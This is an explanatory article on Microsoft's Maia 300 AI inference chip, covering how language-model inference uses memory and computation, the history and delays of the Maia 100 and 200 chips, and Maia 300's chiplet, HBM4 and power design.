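# Microsoft's Maia 300 inference chip and its reliance on Nvidia

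## What did Microsoft announce, and how do AI chips answer a prompt?

Maia 300 is an accelerator, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, that Microsoft designed for its own data centres. It is designed for inference, which is running a trained AI model to answer a request. Microsoft unveiled it on Monday 12 October 2026 in San Jose, California, at the global summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. It is the third generation in the Azure Maia family, named after Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft also runs AI on accelerators from Nvidia, the dominant supplier, whose chips are still called graphics processing units, or GPUs, an older name. A chip like Maia, which a cloud or AI company designs for its own use, is called a custom chip.

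### The announcement of 12 October

Microsoft announced Maia 300 in three posts. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote on X that it was the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon", according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). Scott Guthrie, who runs the cloud and AI business, set out the deployment plan in a blog post. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, a longer post by Rani Borkar and Saurabh Dighe (2026), describes the engineering.

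Starting in 2027, Microsoft intends to install enough Maia chips to draw several gigawatts of electricity, which The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) compares with the output of several large nuclear reactors. Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying Maia will then become the "primary AI inference system for Microsoft products and services". That wording does not cover training new models or the GPUs that Azure rents to other companies.

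Press accounts differ on which chips the gigawatts refer to. Times of Oman applies them to the whole Maia family, while a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), applies them to Maia 300 alone and adds that Microsoft may deploy more than a million of the chips next year. The rollout is due to start in 2027, but Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, reports only that Maia will become the main source of inference capacity "over time".

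On the day of the announcement, Microsoft's data centres were still using the previous chip, Maia 200, and even that was running "limited" workloads for the Copilot assistant, according to Chiappetta (2026) in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*. Microsoft showed specifications and pictures of Maia 300, and the file name of the lead picture in Borkar and Dighe's post includes the words "prototype chip". The design connects four computing chiplets (small pieces of silicon packaged to act as one chip) to 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and Microsoft will mount 96 of the chips in a rack. Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, called the announcement "a plan with specifications attached" and noted that Microsoft had not said what share of its AI work Maia will handle.

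Most of those specifications concern memory. To see why, it helps to follow a single request through a chip.

### From prompt to first token

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a large group of accelerators runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the chip uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. A company trains a given model once or a few times, but runs inference every time anyone uses it.

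Suppose a user pastes in an email thread of about 750 words and asks for a summary. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words, so this prompt is about 1,000 tokens long. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through the model's layers, perhaps 80 in all, in order. In every layer, the chip multiplies the lists by large tables of weights and carries out a step called attention, which updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it.

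This first phase is called prefill. Because the whole prompt is already available, the chip can process all 1,000 tokens together. It fetches a block of weights from memory once and applies it to every token before moving on to the next block. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and software picks one as the first token of the summary.

### Why every further token means another trip to memory

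The model then enters its second phase, decode, in which it writes the answer one token at a time. The chip runs each new token through all 80 layers to get the next one. It cannot process the answer's tokens together, as it did the prompt's, because each one depends on the tokens before it.

Each of those passes needs the same weights. The obvious remedy would be to keep them right beside the arithmetic circuits, and the obstacle is space. An accelerator has two main kinds of memory:

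- **SRAM** sits on the processor itself. It is very fast, but each bit typically takes six transistors, so a chip has room for only a little. Maia 200 has 272 megabytes, about as much as fifty or sixty songs on a phone.
- **HBM**, high-bandwidth memory, consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. It packs data far more densely and holds the model and its working data. Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes, as much as thirteen laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

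Neowin's *Microsoft announces Maia 200, its 2nd-gen AI accelerator for cost-efficient inference* gives both capacities. A hypothetical model with 100 billion one-byte weights would occupy 100 gigabytes. Each of its 80 layers would take up about 1.25 gigabytes, so Maia 200's SRAM could hold roughly a fifth of one. By the time a token has passed through the last layer, later weights have replaced the first layer's in SRAM, so the chip must fetch all the weights from HBM again for the next token.

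How long that takes depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. Neowin reports that Maia 200 has a bandwidth of 7 terabytes per second (TB/s). At that speed, reading 100 gigabytes still takes about 14 milliseconds.

The arithmetic takes far less time. Its speed is usually measured in petaflops, and one petaflops is a million billion operations a second. Microsoft (2026) put Maia 200 at more than 10 petaflops with 4-bit numbers and more than 5 with 8-bit numbers. Running one token through the imaginary model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or 200 billion in total. At 5 petaflops, that takes 0.04 milliseconds.

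| Phase | Weights read | Time to read them | Operations | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1,000 tokens | 100 GB | 14 ms | 200 trillion | 40 ms |
| Decode, 1 token | 100 GB | 14 ms | 200 billion | 0.04 ms |

These times assume peak rates, which no chip sustains, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so a chip with more petaflops would finish sooner. In decode, the reading takes about 350 times as long as the arithmetic, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly double the speed of the answer, while doubling the speed of the arithmetic would barely change it. Peddie likewise writes that prefill tends to demand heavy computation and that decode often waits for data from memory. For the user with the email thread, prefill takes 0.04 seconds, and a 300-token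 summary then takes more than four seconds.

Real systems ease this bottleneck in several ways. Operators split a large model across many chips so that each reads only its own share of the weights, though the chips must then exchange data constantly. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. Many current models also use only some of their weights for each token. The most important remedy is batching, in which the chip applies each block of weights to tokens from many users' conversations before fetching the next block. With about 350 conversations processed together, the imaginary model's arithmetic would take as long as reading its weights, leaving the chip with almost no idle time.

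### The KV cache, and why long conversations cost more

A second body of data, the KV cache, limits batching. During attention, every layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The chip compares the newest token with the keys of all the earlier ones to find how relevant each one is, then blends their values in proportion. Because a token draws only on what came before it, its key and value never change once computed, so the chip stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, the chip would have to repeat prefill, over an ever longer text, for every token it wrote.

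The cache saves arithmetic but uses more memory. If each of the 80 layers stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value, at one byte per number, every token adds about 164 kilobytes to the cache. The email thread takes 164 megabytes, which fits easily. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, takes 16.4 gigabytes. The chip has to read the cache as well as the weights for each new token.

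All users share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own KV cache, which limits how much batching helps. After loading the 100-gigabyte model, Maia 200 would have 116 gigabytes left for caches. That is enough for about 350 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, and the chip could produce about 15,600 tokens a second across them. Only seven of the novel-length conversations would fit. The chip would then spend more than half its reading time on their caches and produce about 230 tokens a second in total, while drawing similar power.

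Conversations as long as a novel are no longer unusual. Peddie lists long documents and agents among the workloads Microsoft intends for Maia 300. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. They call the model many times, often with a longer context each time.

### Smaller numbers

Storing each number in fewer bits is a cheaper way to relieve memory than adding more of it. Weights are commonly 16-bit numbers when training ends. The FP8 and FP4 formats use 8 and 4 bits, which shrinks the imaginary model from 200 gigabytes to 100 and then to 50. At 50 gigabytes the chip needs only 7 milliseconds to read the weights, so a lone user's answer arrives twice as fast as at 100. Borkar and Dighe, quoted by Deutscher, write that "Narrower representations reduce memory footprint and data movement". The arithmetic speeds up too, because circuits for short numbers are smaller and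 more of them fit on a chip. This is why Maia 200 has two petaflops figures, and why a buyer can learn very little from a petaflops figure without its number format.

Using fewer bits reduces precision. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Crudely converting a model to four bits would ruin it. Formats such as MXFP4 avoid much of this damage by giving each group of 32 numbers a shared scaling factor, so the 16 values can cover a wide range in one group and a narrow range in another. The factor adds a quarter of a bit per number. How much accuracy a model loses depends on the model and on how carefully engineers convert it. Some engineers keep the more sensitive parts in 8 or 16 bits.

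### Racks and the limit on power

Serving a large model to millions of people takes many accelerators. Engineers mount them in racks, cabinet-sized units that also hold power supplies, network switches and cooling. A current Nvidia rack, the GB300, contains 72 GPUs and uses about 142 kilowatts, according to The Express Tribune. That is roughly the average draw of 120 American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the densest racks cool their chips with liquid instead of relying on fans.

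A data centre's grid connection limits how many chips it can run. If a site has a 100-megawatt supply and uses a fifth of it for cooling and other overheads, the remaining 80 megawatts can power about 560 such racks, or roughly 40,000 GPUs. The operator could not power more racks even if it had the money and floor space for them. A bigger connection can take years because it may need new lines, substations or power plants, and The Straits Times notes that AI is already straining power grids and pushing up costs.

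With the power supply fixed, the operator can increase output only by getting more from each unit of power. The industry measures this in tokens per megawatt, the rate at which a system produces tokens divided by the power it draws. A site filled with racks that produce 10% more tokens per megawatt can serve 10% more requests from the same power connection. Microsoft led its announcement with this measure, claiming that Maia 300 will deliver 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". Memory directly affects the measure because a chip still draws power while it waits for data, and moving the data also uses energy.

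## How did Microsoft arrive at a third chip of its own?

Microsoft built its first accelerator, Maia 100, for both training and inference, and gave it little of the memory that decode depends on. It announced the chip in November 2023, after Amazon, Google and Meta had shown theirs (Patel and Xie, 2023, *Microsoft Infrastructure*). Nvidia's GPUs were scarce at the time, and a month before the announcement, Gardizy's *Microsoft to Debut AI Chip Next Month* said the chip could make Microsoft less reliant on them.

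### Maia 100, one large chip for everything

Maia 100's design was already old when the chip appeared. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell*, which summarises reporting by the technology news site The Information, the design dates from 2019 and Microsoft originally intended it for image processing. ChatGPT came out three years later. Semi Doped's *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200*, a podcast with one of the programme's senior engineers, describes Maia 100 as a "pre-GPT accelerator".

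Two Microsoft engineers, Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024), presented *Inside Maia 100* at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. They gave the chip's area as about 820 square millimetres, close to the largest single chip that manufacturing equipment can print. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it on its 5-nanometre process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.) The chip has 64 tiles, small processors that each combine a unit for multiplying tables of numbers, a more flexible vector processor and some SRAM. The diagram also includes an image decoder, which is consistent with the account of the chip's origins, although GPUs have image decoders too.

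Maia 100's main number formats used 6 and 9 bits and, like MXFP4, gave each group of numbers a shared scaling factor. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* calls these formats proprietary, but Microsoft described Maia 100 as the first chip to use MX, an industry standard it had released with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The published standard has 4-, 6- and 8-bit formats but no 9-bit one, so Maia 100 used the same general approach without matching the formats other chipmakers later adopted.

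Memory was the more serious limit. Maia 100 has 64 gigabytes of HBM2E, an older type of HBM, with 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth. TechSpot compared that capacity with 80 gigabytes on Nvidia's H100 and 192 on its B200. ServeTheHome (2024) pointed out that by using older memory, Microsoft did not have to compete with Nvidia and AMD for the newest kind. But the 100-gigabyte model from the earlier example would not fit on one chip. Two Maia 100s sharing it would each need about 28 milliseconds to read their half, twice as long as a single Maia 200 needs to read the whole model.

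Sources disagree about how much Microsoft used Maia 100. Xu and Ramakrishnan presented it as "designed specifically for Azure to run production OpenAI models", and ServeTheHome reported that Microsoft ran each chip at 500 watts in production. The Decoder writes that in mid-2025 Microsoft was only testing Maia 100 internally and was not using it for ChatGPT or Copilot. In *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, marked it "Internal" on a slide that also listed the Nvidia and AMD chips customers could rent. Some Maia 100s may well have run production workloads, but the chip did not replace GPUs in any major service.

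### The decision to leave training out

Microsoft settled on inference for its next chip in 2022 and 2023, according to Semi Doped. Techzine, which interviewed Andrew Wall, general manager of Azure Maia, puts the time from first design to rollout at 18 to 36 months. The designers of a chip for 2026 therefore had to guess that far ahead what it would run.

Microsoft could already see the case for an inference chip in its own data centres. Techzine writes that Azure soon needed far more computing power to run ChatGPT than it had needed to train the model behind it. Microsoft used GPUs for both jobs because they were the best chips it could get in quantity.

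Dighe told Semi Doped that Maia would look very different, with higher power consumption and other compromises, if Microsoft had pursued peak performance or tried to cover training as well as inference. His team ruled those designs out early and optimised for the price of inference alone.

An inference chip can save on both arithmetic and networking. Training usually needs plenty of 16-bit arithmetic because it makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, which very short number formats can round away. An inference chip can devote more of its area to 4- and 8-bit circuits. Training also spreads one job over thousands of chips that must repeatedly combine their adjustments, and a slow exchange holds up all of them. Dighe and Levin (2026) write in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* that inference needs only "moderate synchronization", which let Microsoft build a cheaper network than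 a training system requires.

Microsoft made this choice before reasoning models existed, and its designers could hardly have counted on the demand those models would create. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Each token of that working requires another decode step, so these models greatly increased demand for the work Microsoft had chosen.

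Wall places Maia 200 between a general-purpose GPU and the more specialised inference chips of Cerebras and Groq. It speeds up the operations that language models are known to need, but keeps enough general-purpose capacity to run future models. Techzine considers this compromise risky because the chip doesn't compete with GPUs in training and isn't as efficient as possible on current models.

Microsoft also planned a separate training chip. It cancelled that project in early 2024, The Decoder reports, leaving its own accelerators with no role in conventional training. Maia 200 can still help to make new models. Guthrie wrote in Microsoft's launch post, *Maia 200*, that the company's Superintelligence team would use the chip for reinforcement learning and for generating training data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, software scores them, and training adjusts the weights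 towards the better ones. Writing the answers is inference, so an inference chip can do it while other hardware updates the weights.

### A delay of at least six months

Microsoft had hoped to install its second chip, code-named Braga and later launched as Maia 200, during 2025. That June, The Information reported that mass production had slipped by at least six months, into 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025), three people involved in the work told The Information about the delay and blamed it on unexpected design changes, too few staff and high turnover.

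Some of the design changes came from OpenAI, the main intended user, which asked for new features late in development. Adding them made the chip unstable in simulation. The Decoder writes that managers still kept the original deadline for freezing the design, and that the pressure led to a wave of resignations. Some teams lost up to a fifth of their members, according to TechSpot.

The lost time mattered because Nvidia was already selling Blackwell, its newest generation of GPUs. Reuters reported that Braga was expected to fall well short of Blackwell's performance. The Information's original story warned that slow design work could leave Microsoft's chips even less competitive by the time they reached mass production.

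Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources cited by one publication, The Information, though the launch in January 2026 fits the revised date. Microsoft's Guthrie wrote that models were running on Maia 200 within days of the first packaged chips arriving, and that going from first silicon to the first rack took less than half as long as in comparable programmes. The two accounts can both be true, because the trouble The Information described came during design and Guthrie's comparison starts only after the factory had delivered a chip.

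### What changed in Maia 200

Microsoft launched Maia 200 on 26 January 2026. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process, and it has more than 140 billion transistors in about the same area as Maia 100.

| | Maia 100 | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm | 3 nm |
| HBM capacity | 64 GB (HBM2E) | 216 GB (HBM3e) |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 7 TB/s |
| SRAM | about 500 MB | 272 MB |
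| Peak at lowest precision | 3 petaflops (6-bit) | 10.1 petaflops (FP4) |
| Peak at middle precision | 1.5 petaflops (9-bit) | 5.07 petaflops (FP8) |
| Peak at 16 bits | 0.8 petaflops | 1.27 petaflops |
| Power | 700 W design, 500 W in use | 750 W design |
| Network, each direction | 0.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s |

Bandwidth grew almost fourfold, slightly more than the 3.4-fold rise in middle-precision arithmetic. Arithmetic at 16 bits grew by only about 60%, the clearest sign of the decision to leave out training. Maia 200's matrix units work only with 8-, 6- and 4-bit numbers, and its vector processors handle longer ones.

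Microsoft also replaced the 6- and 9-bit formats of Maia 100 with the standard FP4 and FP8. NAND Research judges that this makes it easier to move models between chips but loses whatever advantage the old formats had. The matrix units can multiply 4-bit weights by the 8-bit numbers that represent the tokens, which keeps the weights small in memory and preserves more precision than using FP4 for both.

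SRAM, however, shrank to 272 megabytes on Maia 200, just over half of what Maia 100 had. Techzine calls that amount bold and compares it with 192 megabytes on Nvidia's Blackwell. Engineers can choose exactly what stays in this memory. In attention, for example, Dighe and Levin say software can hold keys, values and partial results beside the arithmetic circuits to save trips to HBM.

Microsoft said the new chip delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. The first chips went to a site near Des Moines, Iowa, and the Phoenix area was next. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) noted that it was unclear when Azure customers would be able to use them.

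### One Ethernet network from tray to cluster

Large AI systems often have two networks. A very fast scale-up network lets nearby chips work almost as a single machine, and a slower scale-out network connects groups of these chips through separate network cards. Maia 200 has only a scale-up network, which extends across racks. It uses Ethernet, the ordinary standard for connecting computers, so Microsoft can buy switches from several suppliers.

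Each chip has a built-in network controller, the circuit that divides data into packets and sends them. This avoids the cost and power use of a separate card. The controller can transfer 1.4 TB/s in each direction at the same time, so Microsoft quotes the total, 2.8 TB/s.

The chips sit in trays of four, with a direct link between each pair. When four chips share the weights of one layer, they must combine their results before the model can go on to the next. Microsoft keeps this heavy, frequent traffic on the direct links so that it doesn't have to pass through a switch. Switches in each rack connect the trays, and a second level of switches connects the racks. The largest cluster has 6,144 chips spread over 128 racks, or 48 per rack, half as many as Microsoft plans for Maia 300.

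Ordinary Ethernet can drop or delay packets when a route fills up, which would leave chips waiting. Microsoft therefore added its own protocol, the AI Transport Layer, which spreads the packets of one transfer over many routes at once and controls the flow to limit congestion.

InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) presents merging scale-up and scale-out on one Ethernet network as a feature of Maia 300. The idea goes back to the first chip, for which Xu and Ramakrishnan's slides list the "same network for both scale out and scale up". Microsoft has therefore kept this choice through three generations while changing the chip's number formats, memory and purpose.

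### What Microsoft disclosed at Hot Chips in August 2026

Microsoft returned to Hot Chips seven months after the launch. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the talk covered the architecture in more detail than anything before it and introduced the name "software-defined local access" for the design principle.

In Maia 200, software plans the movement of data in advance, when it translates the model into instructions for the chip, whereas in most processors hardware selects which data to keep close by during the calculation. Maia 200's arithmetic units use only data already in their local memory. Separate circuits fetch the next batch while the units work, and signals called semaphores indicate when each unit's data is ready. The approach suits language models because every token passes through the same layers in the same order, which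 makes much of the data traffic predictable. It also avoids some of the traffic across the chip that shared access would cause.

The drawback is that programmers have to do more work to tune their code to the hardware. Xu and Ramakrishnan report that on the earlier Maia 100, a widely used attention routine took hundreds of lines in Triton, a language that works on many chips, and thousands in Microsoft's low-level alternative, where programmers must specify every movement of data.

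In test results also presented in the talk, Maia 200 came very close to its theoretical limit in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. Attention peaked at 1.65 petaflops, about a third of the chip's FP8 maximum. Some of that gap is to be expected, since attention also involves other steps that run on the slower vector processors.

Network speed depended on the traffic pattern. It reached almost 1.3 TB/s when chips added up their results and shared the total, but peaked at about half that, 655 GB/s, when every chip sent different data to every other chip. Models that use only some of their weights for each token depend on the second pattern, because the weights a token needs may be on another chip.

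### Changing plans for the third chip

Before the delay, Microsoft had planned to follow Maia 100 with Braga in 2025, Braga-R in 2026 and Clea in 2027. The Decoder reports that Clea is also called Maia 300, and that Microsoft did not expect to compete with Nvidia, particularly on performance per watt, until that chip.

Braga's problems put the later dates in doubt. In the summer of 2025, executives told the chip team that it would work on less ambitious designs through 2028, according to Investing.com's *Microsoft adjusts AI chip roadmap, scales back designs through 2028* (2025). Zafar, in *Microsoft's In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA*, adds that executives planned an intermediate chip for 2027 that would link two Braga chips and probably be called Maia 280. They believed it could outperform Nvidia's 2027 chips by as much as 30%.

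The chip Microsoft unveiled in October 2026 has Clea's other name, Maia 300, and its 2027 date, but like the proposed Maia 280, it gets its computing power from several pieces of silicon joined together. Microsoft may have revived Clea or given its name to a different design. Wall expects Maia 200 to remain useful for four or five years, so the two chips should run side by side until about 2030.

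## How is the chip built, and why does it favour memory over computing power?

Maia 200 is a single large piece of silicon with six stacks of memory beside it. For Maia 300, Microsoft split the silicon into chiplets, added two more stacks, moved to a faster type of memory, and raised memory bandwidth far more than peak arithmetic speed. Amir (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain*, presents this as a swap, although peak arithmetic speed also rose by about 36%. Microsoft gave up the larger increase it might have had by using the same silicon and power for arithmetic circuits.

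### The parts of the package

Deutscher lists these parts:

| Part | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Compute chiplet | 4 | Multiplies weights, computes attention, holds the SRAM |
| Input-output chiplet | 2 | Moves data in and out of the accelerator |
| Device-control chiplet | 1 | Manages power and monitors the chip's condition |
| HBM4 stack | 8 | Stores weights and KV caches |

TSMC makes the compute chiplets on N2P, a version of its 2-nanometre process. The input-output circuits and the memory controllers, which issue reads and writes to HBM, are on dies separate from the compute chiplets. Peddie writes that Microsoft tuned these dies for bandwidth, connectivity and cost. Some of the supporting chiplets use a 3-nanometre process, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatkozott a Microsoft Maia 300 AI-gyorsítója* (2026), which cites Reuters.

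Parts of this layout carry over from Maia 200. In a paper on that chip, Microsoft describes a device-control block on the main die and arithmetic tiles grouped into four clusters, each with its own SRAM. Each of Maia 300's compute chiplets may be the successor to one of those clusters.

The memory is HBM4, the generation after Maia 200's HBM3e. Eight stacks of 36 gigabytes each provide 288 gigabytes. Maia 200 has six stacks of the same size, so all of the extra capacity comes from the two added stacks. Each stack also delivers more bandwidth, 2.25 TB/s compared with about 1.17, because HBM4 doubles the number of data wires per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. Each wire carries roughly 9 gigabits a second on both chips, so the increase in bandwidth comes from having more wires, about 16,400 in total compared with 6,100 on Maia 200.

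### What splitting the chip gains and costs

Those wires have to leave the silicon at its edges, where a large chip has limited room. Cutting a rectangle into quarters doubles the total length of its edges, although links between the quarters take up some of the added length. Splitting also lets the chip exceed the area that manufacturing equipment can print at once. Maia 200 already fills nearly all of that area, so a single-die successor could have added transistors only by packing them more tightly.

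The other big gain is in manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a process leaves an average of one serious defect in every 10 square centimetres of silicon. A chip of 26 by 33 millimetres, the size Microsoft's paper gives for Maia 200, would have no serious defects about 42% of the time, compared with 81% for a chiplet a quarter as large. (These figures use the simplest yield formula, e to the power of minus the area times the defect rate.) The advantage depends on testing the chiplets before assembly. If the factory joined four untested ones, the chance that all four worked would be 42% again.

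Maia 200's real loss is probably smaller than this, because Microsoft seems to keep chips with a faulty tile and switch that tile off. Some of the chip's clusters have ten tiles and others nine, but Microsoft's benchmark system had nine enabled in each.

Separate chiplets also let Microsoft pay for the newest process only where it helps. Logic circuits still shrink with each process generation, but the circuits that drive signals off a chip hardly do. On N2P, those circuits would take up nearly as much area as on a 3-nanometre process, and each square millimetre would cost more.

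However, a signal that crosses between chiplets uses more energy and takes longer than one that stays on the same die. Each chiplet also needs link circuits that a single chip wouldn't. Assembly is riskier, since a bad joint late in the process can ruin a package that already contains eight expensive memory stacks. The most lasting drawback is that software now has to account for where in memory each piece of data is.

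### 950 watts

Maia 300 has a thermal design power of 950 watts, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft представила ИИ-ускорители Azure Maia 300* (2026) and HardverFokusz.hu. This is the heat the cooling must be able to remove under sustained load, and it is 200 watts more than for Maia 200. Schilling's *Microsoft Maia 300* (2026) gives 1 kilowatt in its headline, which is almost certainly the same figure rounded up.

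Peddie's figure of 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator is the power of a whole rack divided by the number of accelerators in it, so it also includes the power used by switches, host processors and everything else in the cabinet.

### Near memory and far memory

Maia 200 has uniform memory, meaning software can treat all the HBM as one pool. Maia 300's memory is non-uniform. Each compute chiplet has some stacks close by and others at the far end of the package, and Deutscher reports that sending data to a nearby stack is faster. Dividing the eight stacks evenly among the four chiplets would give each chiplet 72 gigabytes of memory and 4.5 TB/s of bandwidth.

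Language models suit this arrangement fairly well. A model with 70 billion 4-bit weights spread over 80 layers takes up 35 gigabytes, or about 440 megabytes per layer. Software can split every table of weights into four and keep one quarter in the stacks beside each chiplet, which then reads about 110 megabytes per layer from its own memory. The chiplets must still exchange partial results, but in a model of this size a token's list has around 8,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Even with several exchanges per layer, the traffic between chiplets is tiny compared with the weights they read from their own memory. Software can also divide the KV cache, because attention consists of many separate comparisons ("heads") that different chiplets can handle.

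Bad placement would waste much of the new bandwidth. If a table sat entirely beside one chiplet, the other three would have to fetch it across the package or wait while that one did the work. Bad placement is harder to avoid with models that use only some of their weights for each token, because nobody knows in advance which weights the next token will need.

### SRAM that software fills and empties

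ServerNews describes the SRAM on the compute chiplets as a scratchpad, a memory whose contents software manages. Deutscher calls it a cache, which is less exact because hardware manages a cache's contents, usually by discarding the data that has gone unused the longest.

That rule works badly for decode because the chip reads all the weights in the same order for every token. By the time it returns to the first layer, a cache that follows the rule has discarded that layer's weights to make room for later ones, and has probably discarded more useful data as well. With a scratchpad, software can stream the weights through a small area and keep the rest of the scratchpad for data the chip will soon reuse.

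A scratchpad is also simpler than a cache, which has to store a label for each block it holds and check the labels on every access. According to Microsoft's paper, this adds 30 to 35% to area and energy and 10 to 15% to delay. In an experiment the paper cites, programmers moved scientific programs from caches to scratchpads by hand, and the programs ran 13% faster on average. That is a modest gain for the extra work, though many of those programs were less predictable than a language model.

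The scratchpad mostly saves trips to HBM for temporary results. Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 The Inference Efficiency Frontier Infographic* (2026) lists the bandwidth of Maia 200's SRAM as 80 TB/s, more than eleven times that of its HBM. During prefill of a 4,000-token prompt on the 70-billion-weight model, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which makes 8 million scores per head. With 64 heads, 80 layers and two bytes per score, the scores take up about 82 gigabytes. A chip that wrote them to HBM and read them back would move 164 gigabytes, almost five times the size of the model. If software works through the scores in small blocks that stay in SRAM, none of that traffic reaches HBM.

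### How software schedules the movement of data

Maia 300 keeps the approach that Microsoft presented at Hot Chips for Maia 200, in which software plans data movement in advance and semaphores coordinate the units. Microsoft's paper shows how a single matrix multiplication proceeds on the older chip:

1. A small control processor queues instructions for the units that copy data and for the units that calculate. It usually runs slightly ahead of them.
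2. A copying engine fetches a block of weights from HBM into the chip's SRAM, and then into the memory of one tile. When the block has arrived, the engine raises a semaphore.
3. The tile's matrix unit already has its instruction, which waits for that semaphore. It starts at once, without asking the control processor.
4. When it finishes, it raises another semaphore. The vector processor can then begin the next step, and the copying engine can overwrite the old block.

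Each instruction can wait for up to two semaphores and raise up to two. The matrix unit's own memory holds enough work for more than 700 clock cycles, about a third of a microsecond, so a short delay in copying does not stop the arithmetic.

Such planning works for most of a language model, because multiplying two tables requires the same memory reads whatever numbers they contain. The main exception is the mixture-of-experts model, in which a routing step sends each token to a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. For these models, the software prepares the copying instructions beforehand, and the tile's vector processor fills in the destinations once they are known.

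Peddie reports that Maia 300 also gets new vector instructions for softmax, the step in attention that turns raw scores into proportions adding up to one. Softmax needs exponentials, which a matrix unit cannot compute. Each tile of the older Maia 200 can perform about 262 trillion 4-bit operations a second in its matrix unit but only 3 trillion 16-bit operations in its vector processor, so the matrix unit can sit idle until softmax finishes.

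### Storing numbers in fewer bits than the arithmetic uses

A chip can store a number in one format and calculate with it in another. Microsoft's paper describes separate storage formats that reduce the number of bits the chip has to hold and move, and circuits in the copying engines that widen the numbers on their way to the arithmetic units without slowing the transfer.

Maia 300 supports an enhanced version of MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which 32 numbers share a scaling factor. In standard MXFP4, each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, and the shared factor is a power of two. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.092. The standard's usual method gives a factor of 1/64, so 0.092 becomes 6 × 1/64, or 0.094. A weight of −0.050 becomes −3 × 1/64, or −0.047, and a small weight of 0.013 becomes 1/64, or 0.016, an error of 20%. Such errors affect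 a model's output less than their size suggests, because each result adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel.

ServerNews notes that the chip's low-precision formats also shrink the KV cache. Halving the bits per key and value doubles the conversation length that fits in the same memory.

Peddie reports that the chip can also store numbers in formats of less than 3 bits each and convert them in hardware. At an average of 2.5 bits, the 70-billion-weight model would shrink from 35 gigabytes to 22. The chip could read it in 1.2 milliseconds, although the arithmetic would take as long as before. Two bits allow only four different values, so the choice of values matters a great deal. In *1-Bit Wonder*, Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) study models trained with such short weights from the start, so that the models can adapt to the lost precision, and choose the allowed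 values by clustering. They consider the approach effective but say that the effect of the number of bits on performance in real tasks is poorly understood. Many comparisons measure only how well a model predicts text. For now, the sub-3-bit formats are better regarded as an option for models trained to use them than as a saving Microsoft can count on for every model.

### Operations per byte

The figures for the two generations show where the improvement went. A teraflops is a thousandth of a petaflops.

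| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 arithmetic | 10.1 petaflops | 13.8 petaflops | 1.36 |
| Peak FP8 arithmetic | 5.1 petaflops | 6.9 petaflops | 1.36 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 1.33 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 2.57 |
| Power | 750 W | 950 W | 1.27 |
| FP4 arithmetic per watt | 13.5 teraflops | 14.5 teraflops | 1.07 |
| Bandwidth per watt | 9.3 GB/s | 18.9 GB/s | 2.03 |
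| FP4 operations per byte read | 1,440 | 770 | 0.53 |

Arithmetic per watt barely improved, even though a newer manufacturing process normally reduces the energy each operation uses. Much of the energy saved probably went to running the memory.

The last row is peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. If a task needs fewer operations per byte than this, the arithmetic circuits are idle part of the time and memory bandwidth limits the speed. Otherwise, the limit is computing power.

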